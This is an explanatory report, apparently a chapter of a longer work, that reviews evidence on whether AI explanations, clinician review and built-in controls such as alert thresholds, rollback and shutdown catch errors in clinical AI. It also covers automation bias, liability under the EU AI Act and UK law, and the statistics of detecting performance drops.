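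In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, seeing GPT-4's reasoning did not lead radiologists to reject more of its wrong diagnoses. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed its diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw a plain diagnosis followed it 25.0% of the time if the brief text with it was correct and 30.6% if it was not. These figures hardly support the study's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct the model's errors.

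Part of the overall gain came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, or one more case out of 20. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this. The advantage was no longer significant when they included only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, although this also removed cases where the AI's help might have mattered most.

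The list of five diagnoses helped radiologists catch errors much less. When its first suggestion was wrong, they followed it between 63% and 80% of the time. Doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early, but a format that resembles good clinical practice can still protect poorly against AI errors. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five seems complete and discourages radiologists from considering anything else.

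A language model can also cite sources for the doctor to read. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians, who each answered 16 questions. After answering each question, they saw the model's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

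| | A source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The right-hand column supports the case for using explanations. Physicians who checked the sources and found no support for a wrong answer almost always kept their own right answer. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, about two-thirds abandoned their right one.

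But Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive sources. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have read the sources more generously. Every physician saw sources, so the experiment cannot show whether having them led physicians to reject more wrong answers.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without explanations, using advice that drew on several types of data. Written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with an explanation and 40.0% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Breaking the advice down by type of data, which gave more detail about where a recommendation came from, measurably reduced how often participants overrode wrong advice.

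### When explanations do help

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports one of the better results for explanations. Radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, one group with an AI that explained its output and the other with an AI that did not. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases. If that figure is their sensitivity, specificity was about 77% with explanations and 68% without. Explanations would then have spared healthy patients needless follow-up without helping radiologists find more disease. Some of the avoided false alarms may have been AI errors that the radiologists caught, but the averages do not show how many.

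Other studies found smaller gains or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, counted 13 studies of explanations and performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that people did worse with explained AI than with unexplained AI.

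Such a count weights small and large studies equally and does not separate right advice from wrong. A meta-analysis could combine results for wrong advice alone, but only if researchers report them separately. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 meta-analysis of people working with language models, but it concerns collaboration in general. It found possible benefits for some tasks, with substantial uncertainty.

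Explanations may also fail because doctors do not consult them when something looks wrong. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, set up a simulated ward with a mannequin, a researcher playing the nurse, and a screen that recommended doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The screen also displayed four kinds of explanation. The 38 intensive care doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones. (The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion.)

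Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of these doctors looked. They paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but they did not pay more attention to the explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor when a recommendation was unsafe. They seem to have recognised a dangerous dose from their own knowledge. The unsafe doses were extreme, though, and a subtler error might have led more doctors to consult the explanation. Since everyone had explanations on the screen, the experiment cannot show what difference the explanations made.

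### Confidence and trust

Researchers often ask clinicians whether they trust an AI system more when it explains its outputs, because that is quicker than testing whether they use it better. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a systematic review, found a positive association between explanations and trust in four of seven medical imaging studies, but more trust helps patients only when the AI is right.

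AI systems with explanations can make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians an insulin-dosing system with explanations. Junior clinicians chose doses more accurately with its help, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Both groups became more confident, so a survey of the senior clinicians' confidence alone would have made the system look useful to them.

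Accuracy can also change without users noticing. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, the type of explanation affected diagnoses but had no significant effect on physicians' confidence or on how useful they found the advice. The radiologists in Spitzer's study rated all the outputs about equally helpful, although they followed wrong diagnoses far more often with the list of five.

A good explanation may even reduce trust. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about several ways to explain how software assessed the spread of cancer. One let them check individual lesions, and their confidence in the AI fell when this exposed an error. A study that measured success by trust would have scored this useful explanation lower. The radiologists put the most trust in the format closest to the way they already reason, but that similarity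 could also make a wrong answer persuasive.

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* cites research suggesting that good explanations may partly make up for trust lost through unreliability. But if an AI image reader has begun to miss cancers, radiologists ought to trust it less, even if its explanations are good. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues that neither users' reported trust nor their final decisions show whether they went back to the image to check.

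### What patients do with explanations

Research on patients is harder to apply, because much of it uses volunteers judging somebody else's case. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* asked people without medical training to interpret radiology reports with the help of AI. When a participant's first answer and the AI's prediction were both wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved participants towards the right answer. The researchers think explanations prompt people to reflect on their own judgement. The result suggests that, as supporters hope, a flawed explanation can sometimes help even people without expertise notice that the AI is wrong.

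A dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests the opposite. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes how they showed lay people and primary care physicians several kinds of explanation, including some from a language model. With the language model's explanations, lay people showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Lay people may have no way to tell which part of a fluent explanation is false.

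*Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021) simulated AI diagnosis for patients and measured satisfaction and trust, which are no better as measures for patients than for doctors. A better experiment would test whether explanations help patients find mistakes. Researchers could put a mistake into volunteers' simulated records, like the wrong entry about chest pain in the triage example, show half of the volunteers the facts behind the decision, and count how many in each group find the mistake.

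### How far vignettes can be trusted

Vignettes let researchers show hundreds of clinicians the same error without endangering anyone, a clean comparison that no clinic could produce. But these experiments usually contain many more errors than a hospital would tolerate. Half of the AI predictions in Jabbour's study came from the biased model, and a quarter of the advice in the Johns Hopkins study was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. Clinicians who see repeated errors may become suspicious within minutes, while a radiologist whose software has been right all month has less reason to look closely.

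Clinicians in an experiment may also be more careful because they know researchers are watching, or less careful because no patient will suffer. Festor's doctors and Spitzer's radiologists had no time limit, unlike the rheumatologist with six patients waiting. But a real doctor can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague. It is therefore unclear whether vignettes exaggerate or understate the danger of wrong advice.

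Evidence from real clinics does not resolve this. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help. Its researchers take this as strong evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the AI. In the Kenyan clinics, by contrast, more than half of the harmful recommendations appeared in the final documentation. Neither study compared advice with and without explanations.

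### A trial that could settle the question

Breast screening would be a practical place for a decisive trial, because radiologists record a decision about every scan and doctors eventually learn which women had cancer. A hospital network would randomly assign its radiologists to one of two displays. Both would show the same score from the same version of the AI image reader, but only one would explain it. Randomizing radiologists works better than randomizing scans, because a radiologist who saw explanations for some scans could apply what they learned to the others. The trial should last at least several months, so that the novelty wears off and habits form.

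False alarms would be easy to study, because the image reader in the earlier screening example produced 99 per 1,000 women. The trial could count how many of them the radiologists dismissed. Missed cancers would be harder to study, because the image reader missed only one per 1,000 women. The organisers could add old scans of cancers that the image reader is known to miss. Each radiologist would agree to this in advance, without knowing which scans had been added. The women in those scans would already have been diagnosed, so nobody would be hurt if the radiologist missed the cancer too. A second radiologist, working without the AI, would still check current patients' scans.

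The main result would be the share of wrong outputs that radiologists reject, with false alarms and missed cancers reported separately. Suppose radiologists reject 40% of the AI's misses without explanations, as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, and the trial aims to detect a rise to 50%. The trial would need about 390 cancers missed by the AI in each group if every judgement were independent. Judgements by the same radiologist tend to be alike, so 740 might be more realistic, or ten for each of 74 radiologists. A radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year would then see one added cancer per 500 scans. Chanda's experiment had only 48 cases in which the physician was right and the model was wrong.

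The trial also has to report how often radiologists reject correct outputs. Otherwise, a display that made them distrust every output would look like a success. The trial should record how long radiologists spend on each scan, because an explanation that takes an extra minute may leave them with less attention for the next woman's scan.

A similar trial of treatment decisions would need to measure more than rejection, because physicians can also correct poor advice by adjusting it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians AI advice about difficult cases. They tested different forms of advice rather than explanations. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose one of the best treatments in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always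 followed the recommendation. When the advice was poor, many chose a treatment close to the recommended one but better.

Researchers could show a third group of radiologists fake explanations on the archived scans, such as heat maps from a network with random weights. If this group rejected as many of the AI's errors as the group with real explanations, the benefit would come from having something extra to look at, not from learning how the model worked.

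One trial would answer the question only for the kind of explanation it tested. If heat maps failed, for example, links to a recording might still work. But if an explanation led radiologists to reject clearly more errors, without a similar rise in rejected correct outputs, regulators would have a good reason to require that kind of explanation. If both groups rejected about 40% of the added cancers, radiologists would have accepted about 60% with or without an explanation, and the hospital would need another way to catch those errors.

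## Whether a supervising clinician can control an AI system

At least on paper, most hospitals already have another way to catch AI errors, which is to have a clinician review each output before anyone acts on it. This is often called keeping a "human in the loop". *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), reports that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this review, but argues that patients cannot depend on it.

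### What only the clinician knows

The best reason to rely on clinicians is that they have knowledge the software lacks. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the advice that GPT-4o gave to staff at 16 Kenyan clinics. Some of the model's mistakes would have been obvious to anyone who worked there. It flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although such readings are common in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. It also read "FGC" in a clinical note as "female genital circumcision", when the clinician had meant "fair general condition".

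A clinician can also refuse an AI system's output immediately, for example by not giving a dose she distrusts, whereas a recall may come more than a year after a device goes on sale. She may catch a fault that nobody foresaw, which automatic monitoring would miss because it detects only what someone has chosen to measure. For an AI scribe that is not legally a medical device, her review may be the only check.

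She also answers to the patient, who can question her, complain about her or sue her. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, one participant said that in fields like healthcare a human should "always be in the loop to ensure accountability and contextual understanding". Others were less strict. One said they would worry about a system that made decisions without human oversight, but added that working without oversight was surely the point of having the system.

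### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes this idea a design requirement. Companies must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing the system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Article 14 | What it could mean for a radiologist using the image reader |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows which scanners the developer tested, and can see that alerts have doubled since Monday |
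| Remain aware of automation bias | Her training includes cases in which the software was wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows how often a score of 8 turns out to be cancer |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | She recalls a woman whom the software rated as low-risk |
| Intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure | She stops the software, and two radiologists read the remaining scans |

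Article 26 also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article limits how many outputs one person may supervise or sets the share of errors that person must catch. A manufacturer could argue that it has complied by providing a stop button, even if the radiologist never has time to decide whether to press it. A stricter regulator could reply that the word "effectively" requires evidence that radiologists do catch errors.

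Article 14 has the same delayed start dates as the other high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 for emergency triage systems and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Like Article 13, it may never bind device manufacturers directly.

### Responsibility without control

Toro-Tobon and co-authors describe an endocrinologist who performs a thyroid ultrasound and sees a nodule she thinks is a harmless cyst. The AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the nodule proves cancerous. Ordering the biopsy is therefore safer for her, even when she is fairly sure it is wrong for the patient.

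They conclude that the rule moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention. Developers also have a commercial reason to welcome the rule. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a product that only supports a clinician's decision is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than one that makes the diagnosis.

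HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a *Lancet* viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who say that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce oversight to cursory approval. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, accepts that some checks belong to the FDA or national laboratories and others to the hospital. But much of the checking is left to whoever is in the room with the patient. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he thinks this is too much and wants policymakers to reduce it.

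Doctors already take responsibility for decisions based on machines they cannot inspect, such as the software that interprets electrocardiograms. No developer can know that a patient's pulse is fast because he has just walked back from physiotherapy. So the objection is strongest against making doctors responsible for faults that only someone else could have prevented. Sebin and Karaman Sebin would divide the work according to who can do it. Developers would answer for data, versions and known limitations, and hospitals for local testing, workload and monitoring. Clinicians would need usable information about uncertainty, the authority to override and enough time to check.

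### The clinician as a liability sink

Lawton and colleagues use "liability sink" for a clinician who absorbs the legal blame for an AI system's failure although she had little control over it. The term is modelled on a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. They compare the clinician to the driver of a self-driving car. They write that in many Tesla collisions the Autopilot software gave up control less than a second before the first impact, but that under a fault-based system such as Britain's the driver would probably still be liable.

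In England and Wales, the clinician is also the easiest person to sue. If the woman who took 50 mg of prednisolone wanted compensation, she could try to sue the scribe's supplier under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but the Act does not appear to count software as a product unless it comes with hardware. Even if the Act applied, the court would assess the product as it was when the hospital received it, so she could not rely on a fault introduced by a later update. If she sued the supplier for negligence instead, she would have to prove that the company was careless, and she has never seen its records.

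The patient's claim against the rheumatologist requires her to show only that he should have noticed the dose before he signed the letter, and that the overdose injured her. The hospital, as his employer, would then have to pay. It might try to recover some of the money from the supplier, but it would have the same difficulty proving fault, and the contract may rule out such a claim. NHS doctors rarely pay damages themselves, but the patient's claim still depends on finding this doctor at fault. Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians involved in such incidents can suffer depression and post-traumatic stress. They also think that many may protect themselves by switching the AI off.

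The doctor might successfully defend himself. Under a test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), he was not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, provided their practice withstands logical scrutiny. If 16 of 20 other rheumatologists signed the same letter in the investigator's test, he could argue that he met this standard, although a court might decide that skimming letters is careless however many doctors do it. If he won, the patient might have nobody left she could realistically sue, so blaming the clinician can fail the patient as well.

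The UK's National Commission recognises the problem. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends and indemnifies doctors. She welcomed the Commission's warning about liability sinks and its view that professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. But she was disappointed that its report made no specific recommendation on product liability law. Her organisation would benefit if developers paid more of the damages, but if she is right about the omission, the government could accept all 44 recommendations without committing to change that law.

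This may also slow the adoption of useful products. The minutes of the National AI Commission's second meeting record that members considered unclear liability a significant barrier. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, published guidance on indemnity for AI alongside the Commission's report. Hospitals can use the guidance to check whether they are covered, but it cannot make a supplier liable.

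Lawton and colleagues would also redesign the software. Instead of recommending insulin, a diabetes system could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood results and risk of a heart attack. The doctor and patient would then discuss the options, and it would be fairer to hold the doctor responsible because the decision would be her own. This seems a better use of her knowledge, but she would be no better able to tell whether the predictions were wrong. Lawton's team therefore still wants product liability law to cover defective AI advice.

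### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias can lead a doctor to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the software has raised no alert. It can affect diligent doctors too. If checking an output takes two minutes and the last 200 outputs were correct, a busy doctor will probably skip the next check and reasonably use the time for other work.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), where 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when it was right, but still only 46% when it was wrong.

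In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes reports on a 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In the study, 225 physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of the targeted decisions when researchers had steered the AI's advice towards harm, compared with 2.0% when the researchers had not.

Alert fatigue is almost the opposite problem. People who receive too many warnings, most of them false, stop responding to them. In the screening example, 99 of the 108 alerts were false, so a radiologist would dismiss 11 alerts for every correct one. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite studies in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as they were repeated, and others in which doctors performing colonoscopies responded less to the software's prompts over a series of procedures. Having other staff filter the alerts first can spare the doctors, but those staff then have to do the work.

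If the hospital raises the threshold to cut false alerts, radiologists will take the remaining alerts more seriously, but they may also be more reassured when the software doesn't flag a scan. They also get little practice at noticing cancers the software misses. At one missed cancer per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year will see about five such cases, and may not learn of any of them until much later, when a woman finds a lump.

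### What happened in the Kenyan clinics

The Kenyan studies show how clinicians respond to AI advice in ordinary practice. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma. In the first study, clinicians pressed a button when they wanted the model's advice and were free to ignore it.

Of the 67 harmful recommendations that reached the final notes, reviewers judged that clinicians had adopted 25 fully and 42 partly. Clinicians did not act on the other 48 of the 115. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had been injured as a result. In 118 encounters, the advice reduced a risk that was already in the clinician's own notes. (The paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated, but the results section says 67 fully and 51 partly.)

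Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This comparison may make clinicians look worse at filtering advice than they were. The team re-examined the most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. If the treatment stayed in the notes, the reviewers could count it as harmful advice adopted, even though the clinician had simply not changed her mind. The reviewers could not know what she was thinking, and one of them contributed 10 of the 37 most serious cases.

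Clinicians more often erred by ignoring good advice. In 362 encounters, they continued with a potentially harmful plan even though the model had given helpful guidance. Some staff had lost confidence in the tool because it gave advice that did not suit their clinics, such as recommending tests they could not order.

The clinics later changed the design. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits, describes a version that runs automatically at key moments and shows a green, yellow or red light, so that clinicians have to review only the most serious warnings. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a similar version in the trial of 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences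 between clinics and clinicians, the result slightly favoured the AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The trial is reassuring about clinicians and AI working together, within the limits of its size and 14-day follow-up. It cannot show that the clinicians' supervision kept patients safe, because no patients received the AI's advice without a clinician. A separate review of 1,000 red alerts suggests that the supervision was often poor. Experts rated the model's advice as safe and appropriate in 918 cases, unsafe or inappropriate in 42 and neutral in 40. But they considered the clinician's decision whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included all 82 cases of unsafe, inappropriate or neutral advice, the other 634 unjustified decisions concerned sound advice. The clinicians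 had full authority to disregard the software and seem to have done so too often.

### When an override does harm

Whether supervision improves on the software alone depends on how often the clinician rejects correct advice as well as how often she rejects wrong advice. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong ones that she rejects, and *w* the share of correct ones that she rejects. Let *H* be the harm from following a wrong recommendation divided by the harm from rejecting a correct one. If rejecting wrong advice always avoids the harm, her supervision helps when:

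$$\frac{e}{1-e}>\frac{w}{H\,r}$$

The intensive care doctors in the study by Festor and colleagues said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful (*H* = 1), their supervision would reduce harm only if more than about 26% of the software's recommendations were unsafe, a rate too high for any hospital to accept. But stopping a safe dose may cause only a short delay, while giving an unsafe one could kill the patient. If giving an unsafe dose is ten times as harmful as stopping a safe one, the threshold falls to about 3.4%.

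The case for a human check is therefore strong when a wrong action is dangerous and a pause does little harm, as with an unusual drug dose. It is weaker when delay is dangerous, or when the software is rarely wrong and clinicians often overrule it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies in which AI alone outperformed people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, but notes that such tasks do not reflect all of clinical practice. The tasks may also give clinicians little chance to use their main advantage, because if a written case contains every relevant fact, they cannot notice for themselves that a patient looks worse than his blood results suggest.

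### A radiologist with a full worklist

Hospitals often document supervision with a clinician's signature. Accurx, which sells an AI scribe, told Healthcare Management that clinicians sign off every note before it enters the record and that the company audits a random sample each month. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* argues that a signature alone does not demonstrate effective oversight, so the audit is a useful addition.

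Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026) propose four conditions for oversight to protect patients, which Duke Health's *Comment* summarises. The clinician needs knowledge of the system, time and attention to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical opportunity to intervene. A radiologist using the image reader from the earlier example might have 100 minutes to read 100 mammograms, an average of one minute each.

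A supervising clinician may know an AI product's average accuracy but not that the supplier updated the product last week, or that it performs worse on images from the older of the clinic's two scanners. Without that knowledge, she has no reason to check one scan more carefully than another. The hospital could show the version number and known weaknesses on her screen if the supplier discloses them.

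Her attention is more limited. The software will flag about 11 of the 100 scans, and about ten of those alerts will be false. If she spends three minutes on each flagged scan, she has 67 minutes left for the other 89, or 45 seconds each. In about one session in ten, one of those 89 will show a cancer that the software missed.

She has the formal authority to disagree. But suppose the hospital requires a written justification each time she dismisses an alert, and each one takes three minutes. Ten false alerts would then take another half hour, leaving 25 seconds for each unflagged scan. The rule is meant to make her careful about overriding the software, but she would be more likely to overlook what the software missed, and she might be tempted to recall healthy women to avoid writing justifications. Other staff may have even less authority. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*,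 which examines the discharge of newborn babies, notes that the person who recognises and escalates a concern does not necessarily make the final decision. A nurse may know that a drafted summary is wrong but have to persuade a doctor to change it.

Whether a supervising clinician can intervene depends on how the hospital uses the software. If the software removes low-risk scans from her list, she cannot reject its output because she never sees it. She can still reject the output if the software only reorders the list, although she may reach the scans at the bottom when she is most tired.

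The hospital could have her record her own opinion before she sees the AI's result, so that it cannot influence her first reading. Lawton and colleagues object that this resolves the problem only when she and the AI agree, since a disagreement puts her back in the same dilemma. A second radiologist could decide those cases, but that would take up some of the time the software was supposed to save. The software could also give fewer opinions. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which selectively withholding recommendations reduced automation bias.

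### Errors a clinician can and cannot catch

An attentive clinician with enough time can catch some errors, but she would miss others even under ideal conditions because she does not have the evidence needed to detect them.

| Error | Can the clinician catch it? |
|---|---|
| A high risk score because the nurse took the patient's pulse after a walk | Usually, if she knows about the walk and can repeat the measurement |
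| An extreme drug dose | Usually, from her own knowledge of safe doses |
| "50 mg" for "15 mg" in a letter | Sometimes, if she remembers the dose or can play the recording, and is not rushing |
| A symptom missing from a drafted note | Less often, because nothing on the page prompts her |
| A cancer in a scan that the software removed from her list | No |
| A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% after an update | No, because one clinic sees too few cancers |
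| Worse performance in a group that makes up one in twenty of her patients | Rarely, unless the difference is enormous |

A hospital can reasonably make the clinician the main safeguard against errors like the first two, if it gives her time to check and does not punish her for taking it. Links to the recording would make it easier to spot the scribe's wrong dose. Detecting the errors at the bottom of the table requires someone who can compare results across many patients.

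Even a clinician who notices a fault can usually protect only her own patients. She can reject every strange alert she sees, but the software may raise the same alerts for her colleagues unless she can reach someone with the power to turn it off.

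## Limits, monitoring and shutdown built into the system

A hospital can decide in advance who may shut the software off, what would justify doing so, and how staff will treat patients without it. Supporters of built-in controls want most of a system's safety to come from arrangements like these because they don't depend on a particular clinician paying attention.

The best evidence for built-in limits may be a software bug shared by two radiation therapy machines. It led to two deaths at Tyler, where the machine was a Therac-25, but only blew fuses in Chicago, where the older Therac-20 had separate circuits to keep the beam off. Students were operating the Chicago machine, so greater vigilance is unlikely to explain the difference.

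A built-in limit works the same way for every clinician's patients, from the first on a long list to the last. But it stops only what somebody foresaw, so a hospital still needs clinicians who can refuse an output.

### Eight ways to intervene

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that a hospital write down what it will measure at each stage, who is responsible, when the results will be reviewed and what will trigger a response. They give no numerical limits, because the acceptable error rate depends on the use, the staffing and the alternative. It helps to fix the trigger in advance because, after a run of bad results, the supplier and the doctor who championed the product will both have reasons to wait for more data.

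The table applies this approach to the image reader and the risk score, from the mildest step to the strongest.

| Step | Who can order it | Possible trigger | How care continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an input | The developer, through an automatic rule | A blurred scan, or a scanner the developer never tested | Radiologists read that scan without the software |
| Restrict use | The hospital's AI safety lead | Many misses on one scanner or in one group of patients | The excluded patients get the usual care |
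| Change the threshold | The clinical service, within the maker's limits | 108 alerts but only 60 appointments | Patients who no longer trigger an alert get ordinary follow-up |
| Pause alerts | The senior doctor on duty | Alerts double overnight, but no more patients are sick | Nurses' observations and simpler warning scores |
| Roll back | The hospital and the maker together | Errors rise after an update | The earlier version, with extra checks |
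| Shut down locally | A named executive or her deputy on call | A serious injury, or a fault nobody can explain | Staff do the whole task themselves |
| Withdraw the product | The maker | A confirmed fault that affects many hospitals | Each hospital's own fallback |
| Suspend the product | The national regulator | A serious risk that the maker has not dealt with | The same, in every hospital at once |

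Having the software refuse an unsuitable input is the least disruptive step, because it affects one patient and requires no meeting. But the refusal has to be conspicuous. If the software rejects a scan and the worklist doesn't flag it, the radiologist may assume that the software read the scan and found nothing. Developers also cannot list every unsuitable input, and software can give a confident answer about an image unlike any in its training data.

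Restricting a system's use is suitable when a fault occurs only under known conditions. If the image reader misses cancers only on scans from the clinic's older scanner, the clinic can keep using it with the newer one. Changing the alert threshold is suitable when the system still ranks patients well but produces too few alerts or more than staff can handle. The clinical service should make this choice openly, because reducing false alerts usually means missing more cancers. A hospital that sets the threshold outside the range the maker allows may also take on some of the maker's legal duties.

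When a hospital pauses alerts, the software can keep calculating scores and storing them out of clinicians' sight. Investigators can then compare the scores with what happened to the patients and tell when it would be safe to restart the alerts. A complete shutdown ends this data collection, but it is the better choice if the software slows the record system, leaks data or might act on its own outputs.

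Rollback helps only if the update caused the problem. If a new mix of patients has made the model less accurate, the old version will probably do no better. The old version may also lack security fixes or fail to accept images from a scanner bought since the update.

Hospitals depend on the maker and the regulator for the two strongest steps. The maker knows who its customers are and can disable software on its own servers within minutes, but it loses revenue by doing so. If it refuses, a regulator can force it to act. The FDA, for example, can order a company to stop distributing a device and to tell users to stop using it if there is a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death.

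In November 2023 the Russian press reported that Roszdravnadzor, the federal health regulator, had suspended Botkin.AI, a program that analyses medical scans, because it threatened patients' lives and health. The reports did not establish what the software had got wrong or whether it had injured anyone. The case suggests that a regulator can stop a clinical AI product nationally, but it is not evidence that the order protected patients, and hospitals elsewhere could learn little from it.

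### An insulin pump that loses its sensor

Switching off a system is safe only if something adequate takes over, as designers can arrange for an automated insulin pump. The pump raises or lowers the patient's insulin using readings that a glucose sensor sends every few minutes. If it simply stopped when the sensor failed, a patient with type 1 diabetes could become dangerously ill within hours.

Some pumps instead return to a preset dose. After about 20 minutes without sensor readings, a pump running Tandem's Control-IQ system stops making automatic adjustments and delivers insulin at the background rate the patient and her clinic programmed in advance. This fallback begins even if nobody notices the fault, and it does not rely on the part that failed. The control software in such a pump need not be a learned model, but the same design would suit one.

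The preset insulin rate is worse than working automation because it cannot respond if the patient's glucose starts to fall. The patient has to know that the pump has switched to the preset rate and check her glucose with a finger-prick test. The preset rate also has to be current. If a child has gained ten kilos since the clinic programmed his pump, the preset rate may give him too little insulin, and nobody will find out until the pump switches to it.

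A hospital's fallback procedures become outdated in the same way. The instructions for working without the risk score may name a ward that has closed, or require two more nurses than the hospital now employs.

### How long it takes to see a fault

Suppose the image reader really does find 90% of cancers. Among 100 women with cancer it should miss about ten, but the number will vary by chance. If the misses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures the usual size of that variation, is:

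$$\sqrt{100\times0.1\times0.9}=3$$

Counts between 4 and 16 would therefore be unremarkable. Twenty misses is more than three standard deviations above the expected ten and would happen by chance about once in 500 times. It is a strong sign that the software, the scanner or the patients have changed.

A clinic that sees two cancers a week needs 50 weeks to reach 100. If sensitivity has fallen to 80%, the clinic should expect 20 misses that year, but chance would keep the count below 20 almost half the time, and an alarm set at 20 would not go off. An alarm set at 16 misses would detect the fall 87% of the time. It would also go off in about 4% of years in which nothing was wrong, so if 100 clinics each used it on their own cases alone, about four a year would investigate a fault that did not exist.

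Pooling cases across clinics removes most of this difficulty. The last two columns show how long one clinic and a group of 50 would each take to collect each number of cancer cases.

| Cancers | Expected misses at 90% | Standard deviation | Expected misses at 80% | One clinic | 50 clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 10 weeks | 1–2 days |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 20 | 50 weeks | 1 week |
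| 1,000 | 100 | 9.5 | 200 | Almost 10 years | 10 weeks |

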